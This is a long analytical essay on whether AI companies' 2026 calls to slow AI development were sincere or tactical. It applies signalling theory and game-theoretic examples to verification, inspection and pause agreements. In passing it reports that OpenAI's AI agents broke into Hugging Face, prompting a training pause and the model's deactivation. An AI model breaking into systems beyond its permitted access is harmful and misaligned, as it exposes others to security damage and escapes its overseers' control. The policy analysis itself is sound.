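None of the developers stopped releasing more capable models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after its June report, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about six weeks of the employees' letter. In the two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Google released several versions of Gemini 4. Between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by five points in about two months, compared with a little over two points at the average pace since September 2024. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, and both companies had begun work on these models before the essay, but progress at the frontier had not visibly slowed by November.

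Fudan University sees the June releases as a contradiction. The releases broke no promise, because Anthropic had offered to pause only if others did, and the July signatories had not asked anyone to slow down. Amodei's September essay is harder to reconcile with what followed. He wrote that "we must slow the pace", but the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Global Times, observed that his company had neither paused nor slowed its own work. His plan left the speed limits to a later stage, after companies and governments had agreed on them, but a reader who knew only the essay's boldest sentence would have expected a change sooner.

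Spending also rose. Global Times lists agreements by Anthropic to buy computing power worth $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale, more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon, and about $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX. These contracts show that Anthropic expected to need far more computing power, but not whether it would be used to train stronger models, serve customers or test models for safety. They would leave Anthropic well placed to speed up again after a slowdown.

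The companies did accept some limits that were to their disadvantage. In April Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. It had widened the group to about 150 by the time of the June report. Altman said OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in, though Axios doesn't report for how long. OpenAI also told Fortune's Nolan that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted access to it. Each company took these steps in response to particular dangers, without waiting for its competitors.

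Anthropic's use of outside evaluators is the only part of the September plan that a company adopted alone. The evaluators could make a later agreement easier to verify, but they don't slow development by themselves. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take back any power it gives METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example. By December six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters, but they had not agreed to a common limit on the speed of development.

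The most disruptive restrictions of the summer came from the US government. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reported, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted versions. The companies were asking for government help with a slowdown just after the government's rather improvised restrictions had interrupted their sales. They may have been motivated partly by a wish for more predictable rules, though nobody has produced evidence of this.

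### Catching up, or staying ahead

Musk is the most natural person to suspect of wanting to catch up. His company was behind in both 2023 and 2026, and he said so himself in July. But Amodei's essay was poorly suited to helping xAI catch up. In it, Amodei asked every frontier company to admit evaluators and accept common limits, and he didn't set a threshold that would restrict Anthropic but not xAI.

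Musk also had a reason to want Anthropic to keep growing, since its payments to SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, would come to $15 billion a year. A slowdown could cost SpaceX a great deal of money if it reduced Anthropic's demand for computing power, but could help the company if it only gave xAI time to improve. Musk's three-word reply doesn't indicate which he expected. The claim that in September he wanted time to catch up is inferred from his position alone. There is more evidence for the same claim about 2023, when he had kept quiet about a new company.

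The more common accusation was that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the September proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He had argued in June that Anthropic was using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, similarly told Global Times that the front-runners wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into permanent barriers for everyone else.

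This claim gets some support from Amodei's open wish to preserve American developers' commercial advantage and from Karpf's point that Anthropic already does the testing it wants to make compulsory. These facts establish that the plan was compatible with Anthropic's interests and that Amodei had thought about those interests, but not that protecting the lead was his purpose. Sacks and Zhang offer no internal document or former employee's account showing that it was, and both belong to camps that would lose if American companies got the rules Amodei wanted.

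Some critics were unsure which of the two motives applied. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research whom Fudan University cites, asked whether Anthropic was trying to keep the competitors in their current order or to hold others back while it developed its own systems further. If the same proposal can be evidence of either weakness or strength, it is not very good evidence of either by itself.

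### China and the share sales

Chinese commentators saw the calls for restraint as an attempt to contain their country. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecommunications specialist, who thought that American companies had become nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. Ma predicted that no company would itself slow down. Beijing attributed the calls to a "Cold War playbook", and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun asked all countries to develop AI openly and inclusively. Qi quotes officials and analysts but no Chinese developer, so the article does not show what DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba would have accepted.

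Keeping democracies ahead of China is the best documented of the competitive aims, because Amodei stated it. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and asked for continued limits on chip exports and stronger action against distillation. He also wanted to bring China under similar limits on speed. For China, that would mean accepting a slowdown while its main competitor kept the better chips.

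Containing China was not necessarily the reason for the proposed slowdown. A company that wanted only that could have asked for tighter export controls and continued at full speed, which is roughly what American officials preferred. Amodei told CBS News that China's possible refusal to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, so he apparently saw the competition as an obstacle to a slowdown. Qi's article avoids this problem by treating both sides of the American debate as containment. On that reading, Amodei wants to hold China back by slowing down and Mike Johnson by refusing to slow down, and it's hard to see what American proposal could count against the theory.

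Another explanation was the timing of Anthropic's share sale. The company had completed a $65 billion funding round at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, and it filed confidentially for a public listing on 1 June, three days before its report. In September, the essay appeared the day after Reuters reported plans to raise $100 billion. Fudan University pointed out that the evidence of danger was also good advertising, since a company whose AI writes most of its code must have very capable AI. Zhang suggested to Global Times that if revenue growth weakened, the company could present the slowdown to investors as a sign of responsibility.

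The dates are documented, but any motive inferred from them is guesswork. Anthropic had a funding round, a filing and a planned share sale within four months, so almost any major statement it published that summer would have fallen close to a financial event. The effect on investors is also unclear. A warning that the next systems could wreck the internet may make a company look powerful, but it may also make regulation and lawsuits seem more likely. Pigman thought in June that Musk might dislike a global pause because SpaceX was about to sell shares. A coming share sale was thus used to explain both Anthropic's support for a pause and SpaceX's expected opposition.

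Karpf's stronger point about the sale doesn't rely on the dates. He writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Once a company has public shareholders, its managers will find it harder to give up revenue for safety, so by going ahead Amodei made a future slowdown more difficult for his own company, whatever his reasons for wanting one.

### The evidence of alarm

Some evidence suggests that many people calling for restraint were frightened. Altman, who had mocked Anthropic's warnings before the summer, described the break-in at Hugging Face as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI stopped training for a time without any agreement that others would do the same. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher, resigned from Anthropic shortly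 before Amodei's essay and told the BBC there was a strong chance that "we could all die" unless development slowed, according to TechRadar. An employee who resigns gives up a salary and has no competitive position to defend.

But an employee's fear is only indirect evidence of a chief executive's. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026 is more direct evidence of how the company acts when its principles cost it money. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in response the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Fudan University interprets the refusal as part of a carefully built reputation for responsibility. The refusal may have served that purpose too, but Anthropic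 could have built a reputation at lower cost. However, the dispute concerned how customers use AI, and a company willing to lose revenue over weapons might still be unwilling to lose it by slowing down.

Other critics doubted the danger. In June, Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because it showed AI speeding up programmers under human supervision and then warned about AI that improves itself. Marcus was not opposed to all restraint, and had signed the pause letter in 2023. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argued that current kinds of AI systems lack the understanding of the physical world that general intelligence would need. Both wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither objection depended on which developer was ahead. If they were right, Amodei could be sincere and the slowdown he asked for would still be unnecessary.

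## How to tell a tactical call from a sincere one

Either self-interest or sincere concern could explain Musk's signature in 2023 and Amodei's essay in 2026, and a developer with either motive could have used the same words. To tell the motives apart, an observer has to find something that a sincere developer would do and a tactical one would avoid.

### Why words alone say little

*Cheap talk* is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and doesn't bind it to anything. It can still be informative. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can reveal everything it knows, but if one can gain only what the other loses, the listener learns nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that between these extremes, the speaker gives a vague report, which tells the listener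 only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose that B knows how dangerous the next systems are, and A, which must decide how long to pause, doesn't. The right pause for A is equally likely to be any length from zero to 12 months, and B always wants A to pause two months longer than that so that B can catch up. If A believed exact figures, B would add two months to each one, so A ignores them. But B can credibly say "short" when the right pause is under two months and "long" when it is over two. A then pauses for one month or for seven, the middle of each range. When the right pause is exactly two months, B wants four, which is equally far from one and seven. When the right pause is shorter, B prefers one month to seven, and when it is longer, B prefers seven, so B has no reason to lie. If B wanted three extra months or more, it would always say "long", and A would learn nothing.

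A vague statement isn't necessarily dishonest. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a forum post of June 2026, treats the deliberate vagueness of Anthropic's report as a sign that companies will not lead a slowdown. But an honest company whose interests differ from its audience's would gain little by describing the danger more precisely, because the audience would discount the extra detail. It could, however, be more precise about its own commitments, for example by naming the conditions under which it would stop.

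In this example, B at least has to accept the pause A chooses. A developer that expects everyone to refuse doesn't expect to have to pause at all, so it can call for a pause it would hate. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. If he was right about that chance, Anthropic risked very little by making the call, whatever its motive.

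### How much an act reveals

Signing an open letter is weak evidence of sincerity if tactical developers would sign almost as readily as sincere ones. Suppose a group contains 100 developers of each kind, and 90 of the sincere and 80 of the tactical would sign. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a signatory is sincere is 90 in 170, or 53 per cent, up from 50 per cent before signing. Accepting intrusive inspection is stronger evidence if few tactical developers would agree to it. If 80 of the sincere and 20 of the tactical would accept, a developer that accepts has an 80 per cent chance of being sincere.

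| Act | Sincere developers that do it | Tactical developers that do it | Chance of sincerity if a developer does it | Chance of sincerity if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a letter | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Accept intrusive inspection | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Offer inspection, sure that others will refuse | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |

The rates are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of one group's rate to the other's. An observer learns more from a developer's refusal to sign a popular letter than from a signature, because few developers refuse. An offer of inspection loses most of its value as evidence when the proposer is sure nobody will accept it.

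The result also depends on the observer's initial belief. An observer who starts with a 20 per cent belief that a developer is sincere reaches only 50 per cent after the developer accepts inspection. A second act with the same rates as accepting inspection would raise the original 80 per cent to 94, but only if the two acts are independent. If the developers that accept inspection are exactly those that would publish their test results, publishing gives no further evidence of sincerity.

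*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show. It also warns that signals change meaning when incentives change. If investors start to reward companies for admitting inspectors, tactical developers will admit them more often, and the 80 per cent figure will fall.

### What a signal has to cost

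A *costly signal* is an act that a sincere party will take and a tactical one usually will not. It must require giving up more than a tactical proposer would gain from being believed, but less than a sincere one would gain.

In the earlier unequal race, B could expect a payoff of 3.6 minus the shared harm if it raced, and 6 if a pause let it draw level. A's agreement to pause is therefore worth 2.4 to B if B sees no danger, and 5.4 if B expects a harm of 3. If B must give up 4 to win that agreement, it will do so only if it expects the harm. It would give up 2 in either case, and 6 in neither.

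Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to abandon, an idea that Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, divided costly signals into four kinds, based on when the costs are incurred and whether they depend on later conduct, and a developer could use any of them.

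| | Owed whatever the developer does later | Depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: equipment that lets outsiders monitor its data centres | Reducible cost: a deposit it gets back by keeping to the pause |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: a fixed ten-year contract with auditors | Tied hands: a fine for leaving the pause |

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either of the two kinds of signal he studied, and they do better on average with the kind that ties their hands. But tying their hands raises the risk of war, because a leader who cannot back down may have to fight. Similarly, a developer that bound itself to a pause could find it hard to restart if a competitor cheated. Fearon also noted that his model's reason for ruling out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

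In Quek's experiments, a small cost usually made a promise no more believable than a free one. The exception was reducible costs, which improved credibility even when they were low. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four categories to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands) and accounting tools for the chips in data centres (instalment costs).

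Companies can also make commitments that discourage restraint. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. Such contracts make it more expensive for a company to act on its warnings, but they don't prove that the warnings are insincere.

### Signals that a cheat can afford

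No fixed fee can separate the two kinds of developer if the tactical one plans to cheat. Suppose an opportunistic B would race in secret during the pause and be sure to win the first prize of 10. It gains 6.4 from A's agreement, while the frightened B gains 5.4. The opportunistic B would therefore pay any fee the frightened B would pay.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same problem between governments. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI were about to give it overwhelming power. Without that assurance, a frightened rival might attack first. An aggressive United States would have even more reason to prevent that attack than a peaceful one, because it would also gain the chance to dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore copy any signal that imposed the same burden however it later behaved.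 Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk.

They describe two further difficulties. The first is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The second is the type shift problem, in which the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Both apply to AI companies, whose boards can replace a chief executive. But a company is easier to hold to a promise than a superpower is, because the company will probably still have to obey its own country's courts after a breakthrough.

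Patell and Guest see more potential in escrow, where a third party holds something valuable that the owner forfeits by breaking the promise. Suppose B pays a deposit before the pause, and inspectors have an even chance of catching B if it cheats, though too late to take back the prize. Keeping the pause is worth 6 to B, and cheating is worth 10 minus half the deposit. With any deposit above 8, even an opportunistic B prefers to keep the pause, and an honest B gets all its money back. A still wouldn't know which kind of B it was dealing with, but it would have less need to know because both kinds would prefer to keep the pause.

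A deposit of 8 equals the full difference between first and second prize, and few companies could raise that much. Patell and Guest also expect governments to refuse to deposit enough to deter an aggressor. They suggest that a country could instead keep many of its AI chips in another country, where the host could seize or destroy them, and use them remotely. They admit that this is far outside normal policy. But if rivals doubt that overwhelming power is possible, or that the United States is close to it, a weaker signal could be enough to keep the peace.

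### Trust built in small steps

Rivals can also test each other with a small agreement before a large one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of the theory. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. The second round has these payoffs:

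| | Both cooperate | Player cheats a cooperative partner | Partner cheats player | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign player | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hostile player | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the size of the first step compared with the main agreement. Let t be the chance, in each player's view, that the other is benign. The first step reveals everyone's type if benign players cooperate in it and hostile ones don't. By pretending to be benign, a hostile player gives up α in the first round and can expect to gain 2t in the second by cheating a partner who now trusts it. By cooperating, a benign player gives up α(1 − 2t) in the first round, because its partner may be hostile, and can also expect to gain 2t in the second. When t is below one half, the first step therefore separates the two types if

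2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

If each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is benign, the first step should be between two thirds and twice the size of the main agreement. If the chance is one in ten, the first step should be between 0.20 and 0.25 times that size. Greater distrust calls for a smaller first step and leaves less room for error. Two AI developers might begin with a short joint pause on one kind of training. The pause should be long enough that a tactical developer won't simply keep to it and wait for the main agreement, but short enough that a sincere one will risk going first.

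Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all students, who played for small sums. As predicted, cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was benign when it was riskier. Benign players made under 60 per cent of cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. But trust was harder to build than the theory implies. When players believed there was a one in three chance that the other was benign, pairs of benign players still ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are only a rough guide to how chief executives would behave, but sincere developers who start out distrustful may well fail to recognise each other too.

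### Five tests of a proposer

Observers of AI companies rarely see a deposit or a well-chosen first step, so they usually have to judge a call for restraint by the developer's record and the details of its proposal.

One test is whether the developer held the same view when its rank was different. If it asked for restraint both while leading and while trailing, a wish to catch up cannot fully explain the call. Altman did better on this test than most by supporting a slowdown just after OpenAI had released the top-scoring model. But the danger can change along with the rank, as Amodei says it did between 2023 and 2026, in which case an honest person would change position too. The test also cannot be applied to a developer that has always trailed. It also helps if the proposer said in advance what evidence would change its mind. DuPont did so in 1975, although it then disputed the evidence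 for more than a decade.

A more demanding test is whether a trailing developer would accept terms that keep it behind. A pause that preserves A's four in five chance of coming first gives B no competitive gain. If joining had any drawback, B would therefore refuse unless it feared the danger and wanted the safety. But B might accept a freeze that looks neutral for tactical reasons, because it expects its new chips to shorten the catch-up time. A sincere B might also refuse, because it considers A's dominance dangerous in itself or because its investors would leave if it agreed to stay second.

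Observers can also ask whether the limit covers the proposer's own strengths. A call to cap computing power is more credible when it comes from the developer with the most computing power. But an honest competitor may have to propose a rule that hurts only the leader, as with the earlier limit on unsupervised work. A tactical proposer can also pass the test by capping its own strength at a level it never expected to reach.

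A developer that plans to cheat would find it hard to fake an offer to admit inspectors first. But the offer is less risky for a trailing developer than for the leader, because the trailing developer has fewer secrets worth copying. A leader might refuse because it fears that its methods would leak and speed up the race. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a first step that avoids this problem, in which a laboratory discloses how it governs itself without revealing what its systems can do or promising to slow down. Laboratories could do this quite easily, but one making a tactical call could do it almost as easily as a sincere one. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests was more convincing because the Soviet Union gave up something it wanted.

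The most direct test is whether the proposer follows through when others agree. A developer that was counting on a refusal then has to stop or find an excuse. Competitors can set this test by accepting in principle and asking for a date. But a sincere proposer may also withdraw, perhaps because the others left out an important competitor or removed the inspections. Joining doesn't prove sincerity either, because a developer can join and then cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, if safety advances at half of full speed and a rival takes six months to notice cheating, the cheat gains a lasting lead of three months of full-speed progress.

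### Why a sincere developer can look tactical

A developer may be behind because it is cautious. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks before the pause letter, says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to release Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is Anthropic's own account, and a company might have commercial reasons to hold back an early product. But if the account is right, Anthropic ranked low in early 2023 partly because it had shown the caution that critics were looking for.

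Caution can slow a developer down, so a low rank could count slightly in a proposer's favour. Suppose half of developers are sincere, and 80 per cent of sincere developers trail, compared with 60 per cent of tactical ones. Learning that a developer trails would then raise the chance that it is sincere from 50 to 57 per cent. But tactical developers have more reason to call for a pause when they are behind. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear which way a low rank should count.

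Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most safety-conscious researchers must not fall far behind, because some dangers appear only in the most capable models. A developer that believed this would have a sincere reason to want to catch up. It could ask for a pause that narrowed its gap with the leaders and count that as part of the safety benefit. A competitor would find this motive hard to distinguish from ambition, and the developer might too.

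Belief and interest often coincide without any intent to deceive. People who fear AI are more likely to join a company that promises to be careful, and such a company will do well under strict safety rules. Its executives may also find it easier to believe arguments that suit them. An executive who came to a belief this way would pass every test of sincerity but could still be wrong about the danger.

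A refusal to pause alone, which critics often treat as proof of bad faith, may instead reflect a concern that a lone pause would only hand the lead to a more reckless developer. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* calls this reasoning plausible at first sight but fundamentally wrong, because it ignores what a lone pause might set off. The post says that Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have alarmed governments, and that a leading company that actually stopped might alarm them more.

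No one can be sure how governments and competitors would react if one developer stopped training models, so continuing to train them is weak evidence that a developer's call for restraint is insincere. It is more useful to ask whether the developer accepts burdens that don't give a reckless competitor the lead, such as paying for verification research or supporting a law that would fine it for breaking its own safety rules. A developer has less excuse for doing neither, since it cannot claim that these steps would be dangerous.

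### When a warning spurs a rival

Calls for restraint often come with a warning about what a developer has found in its own systems. Ding (2026) shows how a true warning can speed up a race in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Dangerous abilities are more common in advanced systems, so a competitor that hears of one will suspect the laboratory has made progress and may bring forward its next training run. Ding cites a case in which OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. But public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April changed OpenAI's release schedule.

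In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger can publish it or stay silent. Publishing helps outside defenders, for example by showing them which software to repair. But if the competitor speeds up in response, a laboratory with an advanced project loses more than one without, because it has a valuable lead to protect. In Ding's numerical example, advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often. Ding also considers adding a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the competitor.

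| | Public warnings only | Confidential channel as well |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that do so | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the competitor speed up | 61% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | −0.16 |

The parameters are illustrative, but the mechanism makes it harder to judge a developer's character. In the example where developers can only warn publicly, two laboratories can have the same evidence and the same reporting burden, and only the less advanced one will publish. The leader's silence doesn't show that it cares less about the danger. A trailing developer gives up less by warning publicly, so its warning is weaker evidence of concern than the same warning from a leader. The exception is a leader too far ahead to catch, because news of its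 progress may discourage competitors and it could issue a warning partly for that reason.

Ding draws a more favourable conclusion about a laboratory whose only gain from a warning is a lower risk of accident. The laboratory has to spend resources checking the evidence and may lose part of its lead, so it will publish only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce the risk by more than a faster competitor would increase it. The model assumes that everyone shares the same accident risk, so such a warning makes everyone safer on average.

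Rewards for warning weaken that conclusion. If publicity brings in customers or investors, a laboratory may publish a warning even when it does more harm than good. In Ding's example, a moderate reward lowers the chance of an accident further than no reward does, because laboratories publish warnings they would otherwise have withheld. With a large enough reward, every warning triggers a faster race, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.08 points. The suspicion that Anthropic's warnings helped its share sale therefore affects what readers can infer from those warnings, but it doesn't make them false.

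### Deciding without knowing the motive

A can often decide without settling B's motive by working out how sure it must be that B will comply. Suppose the shared harm is 3, so racing is worth 5.4 to A and a pause that both keep is worth 6. If B cheats without A noticing, B takes the first prize and the harm still happens, which leaves A with 2 − 3, or −1. A should then accept only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that B will comply. In the earlier example, B's acceptance of intrusive inspection raised the chance of sincerity to 80 per cent, which would not be enough here.

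Now suppose that better monitoring lets A discover cheating early and resume work, so that A still gets 5 if B cheats. A then needs to be only 40 per cent sure that B will comply. If the terms guaranteed A at least 5.4 whatever B did, A could accept the offer even if it didn't trust B at all. A can negotiate the terms, and changing them can therefore help A more than a long investigation of B's character.

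*Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether each country could still catch cheating in time under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause. It does not consider which country suggested the pause or why.

A's calculation depends on the harm being 3. If A has only B's word for that figure, it should ask outsiders to test the systems before agreeing to pause, because if the harm were 1, pausing would leave A worse off even with a partner it trusted completely.

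## How agreements can be protected against use for catching up

If a pause guarantees that A does at least as well as it would by racing, A doesn't need to know why B proposed it. To guarantee that, an agreement has to deal separately with each way B could gain on A: working while A waits, buying chips, cheating, and dragging out the talks or the pause.

### Who has to stop, and from when

A limit that stops only the leader is the easiest to exploit. In the earlier example, A is at 100 points and gains 5 a month, B is at 80 and gains 4, and a threshold at 100 lets B catch up in five months. If the agreement instead freezes every developer within a year of the leader, the gap stays at 20 points. The agreement also needs a rule for developers outside that range. C, at 60 points and gaining 6 a month, would pass the frozen B in under four months and A in under seven, so the agreement has to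 cap C at 80. The drawback is that inspectors have to monitor companies that aren't yet dangerous.

A freeze on training doesn't stop B from absorbing A's methods, so A will also want a ban on distillation. It might want a ban on hiring its researchers too, but private companies could hardly agree to one legally. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies for promising not to recruit from each other.

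A trailing developer can also catch up while the agreement is being negotiated. Suppose developer A has 400,000 chips and developer B has 100,000, and everyone knows that the agreement will cap each developer at the number it owns on the day of signing. If B doubles its stock during the talks while A adds a quarter, B's stock rises from 25 to 40 per cent of A's before the limit begins. Using a baseline from before the talks prevents this. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, measured its cuts in CFCs from each country's consumption in 1986. However, an old baseline is unfair to a developer that has since grown for innocent reasons, and it works only for things that leave records. Chipmakers keep sales records, but people outside a laboratory may not know how good its unreleased model was last year.

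A and B can also protect themselves against C by agreeing that nothing takes effect until every named developer has joined, though this gives each of them a veto. The 1996 test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold based on share of the world's computing power, but a two-thirds threshold could leave out a developer with nearly a third of the chips.

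### Chips, inspectors and the restart

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time needed to catch up shrinks during a pause because both sides keep adding chips. A cap on chips would stop that, but it would also leave fewer chips for serving customers and running safety research, and it would make A's advantage in computing power permanent.

A cheaper rule limits how developers use their chips. The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that each American company might have to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would still earn money, and because the same percentages would apply to everyone, a government could not easily use the rule against a company it disliked. The rule would also preserve the companies' ranking, since one with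 four times as many chips as another would have four times as many for improving its models. But the stock of chips would keep growing, so a company that later broke the rule would have more of them to use.

Inspectors therefore have to get faster as the pause goes on. Suppose A needs two months to restart its research and wants a 90 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme while it can still respond. Given the catch-up times from *Agreements Have a Clock*, inspectors would need the following chance of finding the programme in any one month.

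| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Time left to discover cheating (months) | Chance of discovery needed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 21% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 29% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 46% |

An agreement that fixes the number of inspections at the start will be too weak by the second year. It would be better to fix the chance of timely discovery and let the inspectors decide how often to visit. The required effort also depends on the rival. In the same model, it is about 2.7 times higher for a follower with as much computing power as the leader. This effort includes only the resources inspectors use. Inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also learn things that A would rather keep secret, and political scientists have offered this as a reason arms control is rare.

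Somebody has to decide when the pause begins and ends. B gains by insisting that the danger is unsolved and A by insisting that it is over, so neither should have the deciding vote. A panel of outsiders could apply tests that the parties had agreed on in advance. Its members would need an income that doesn't depend on the developers, or they could have the same conflict of interest as the vice chairman of the boiler-code subcommittee, who worked for M&M. The agreement should also say what happens if the panel can't reach a decision. A would have a reason to obstruct the panel if a deadlock ended the pause, and B would if a deadlock extended it.

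Even a well-protected agreement can let a trailing developer catch up when development restarts. Suppose the panel sets a common ceiling of 110 points for the first six months and 120 for the next six. A reaches each ceiling in two months and waits. B, climbing steadily from 80, reaches 120 after ten months and catches up without breaking any rules. To preserve the gap, the panel would have to give each developer its own ceiling, 110 for A and 90 for B.

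### A reason to sign

Separate ceilings would bar B from building a system as good as the one A already sells. If A's system is safe at 100 points, a copy built with the same care should be safe too, so the panel could not justify B's lower ceiling on safety grounds. The only reason for the lower ceiling is that A would not sign without it. The clauses that best protect the leader are the hardest to defend as safety rules, and a trailing developer will accept them only if it gets something in return.

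The payment B needs can be calculated for the earlier unequal race. With a shared harm of 1, racing gives A 7.4 and B 2.6, and a pause that preserves A's four in five chance of coming first gives them 8.4 and 3.6. But if B's investors leave because they don't want to own the permanent number two, and this reduces B's payoff by 1.5, B gets only 2.1 from the pause and refuses. The pause leaves A better off by 1 and B worse off by 0.5 than racing would, so any payment from A to B between 0.5 and 1 makes both better off. If second place reduced B's payoff by more than 2, no payment could satisfy both.

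Safety research is the easiest thing for A to share, since it protects A as well. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety computing, which would also discourage them from passing off capability research as safety work. It admits that with too much openness, researchers might stop using a company's real production code in their experiments because everyone would see it. A could also give B access to its best model at cost, so that B's customers lose less from the freeze, but this would give B more chances to distil the model.

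Money is the most flexible form of payment, and governments have used it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay for the developing countries' conversion. China and India joined only after that. Payments between companies are legally risky. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company may violate antitrust law if it pays a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug. A payment from A to B for staying behind would look fairly similar.

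### The ratio Japan accepted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what an agreement on restraint can achieve and how it can fail. On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction. The treaty adopted the limits he proposed.

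| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent and 1.67 times at 60 per cent.

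The two sides also argued over the baseline. Hughes counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done, which suited the country with the biggest building programme. The Japanese wanted to leave unfinished ships out. The hardest fight was over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping as unfinished. Japan had commissioned it less than three weeks before the conference opened and insisted on keeping it. In exchange, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

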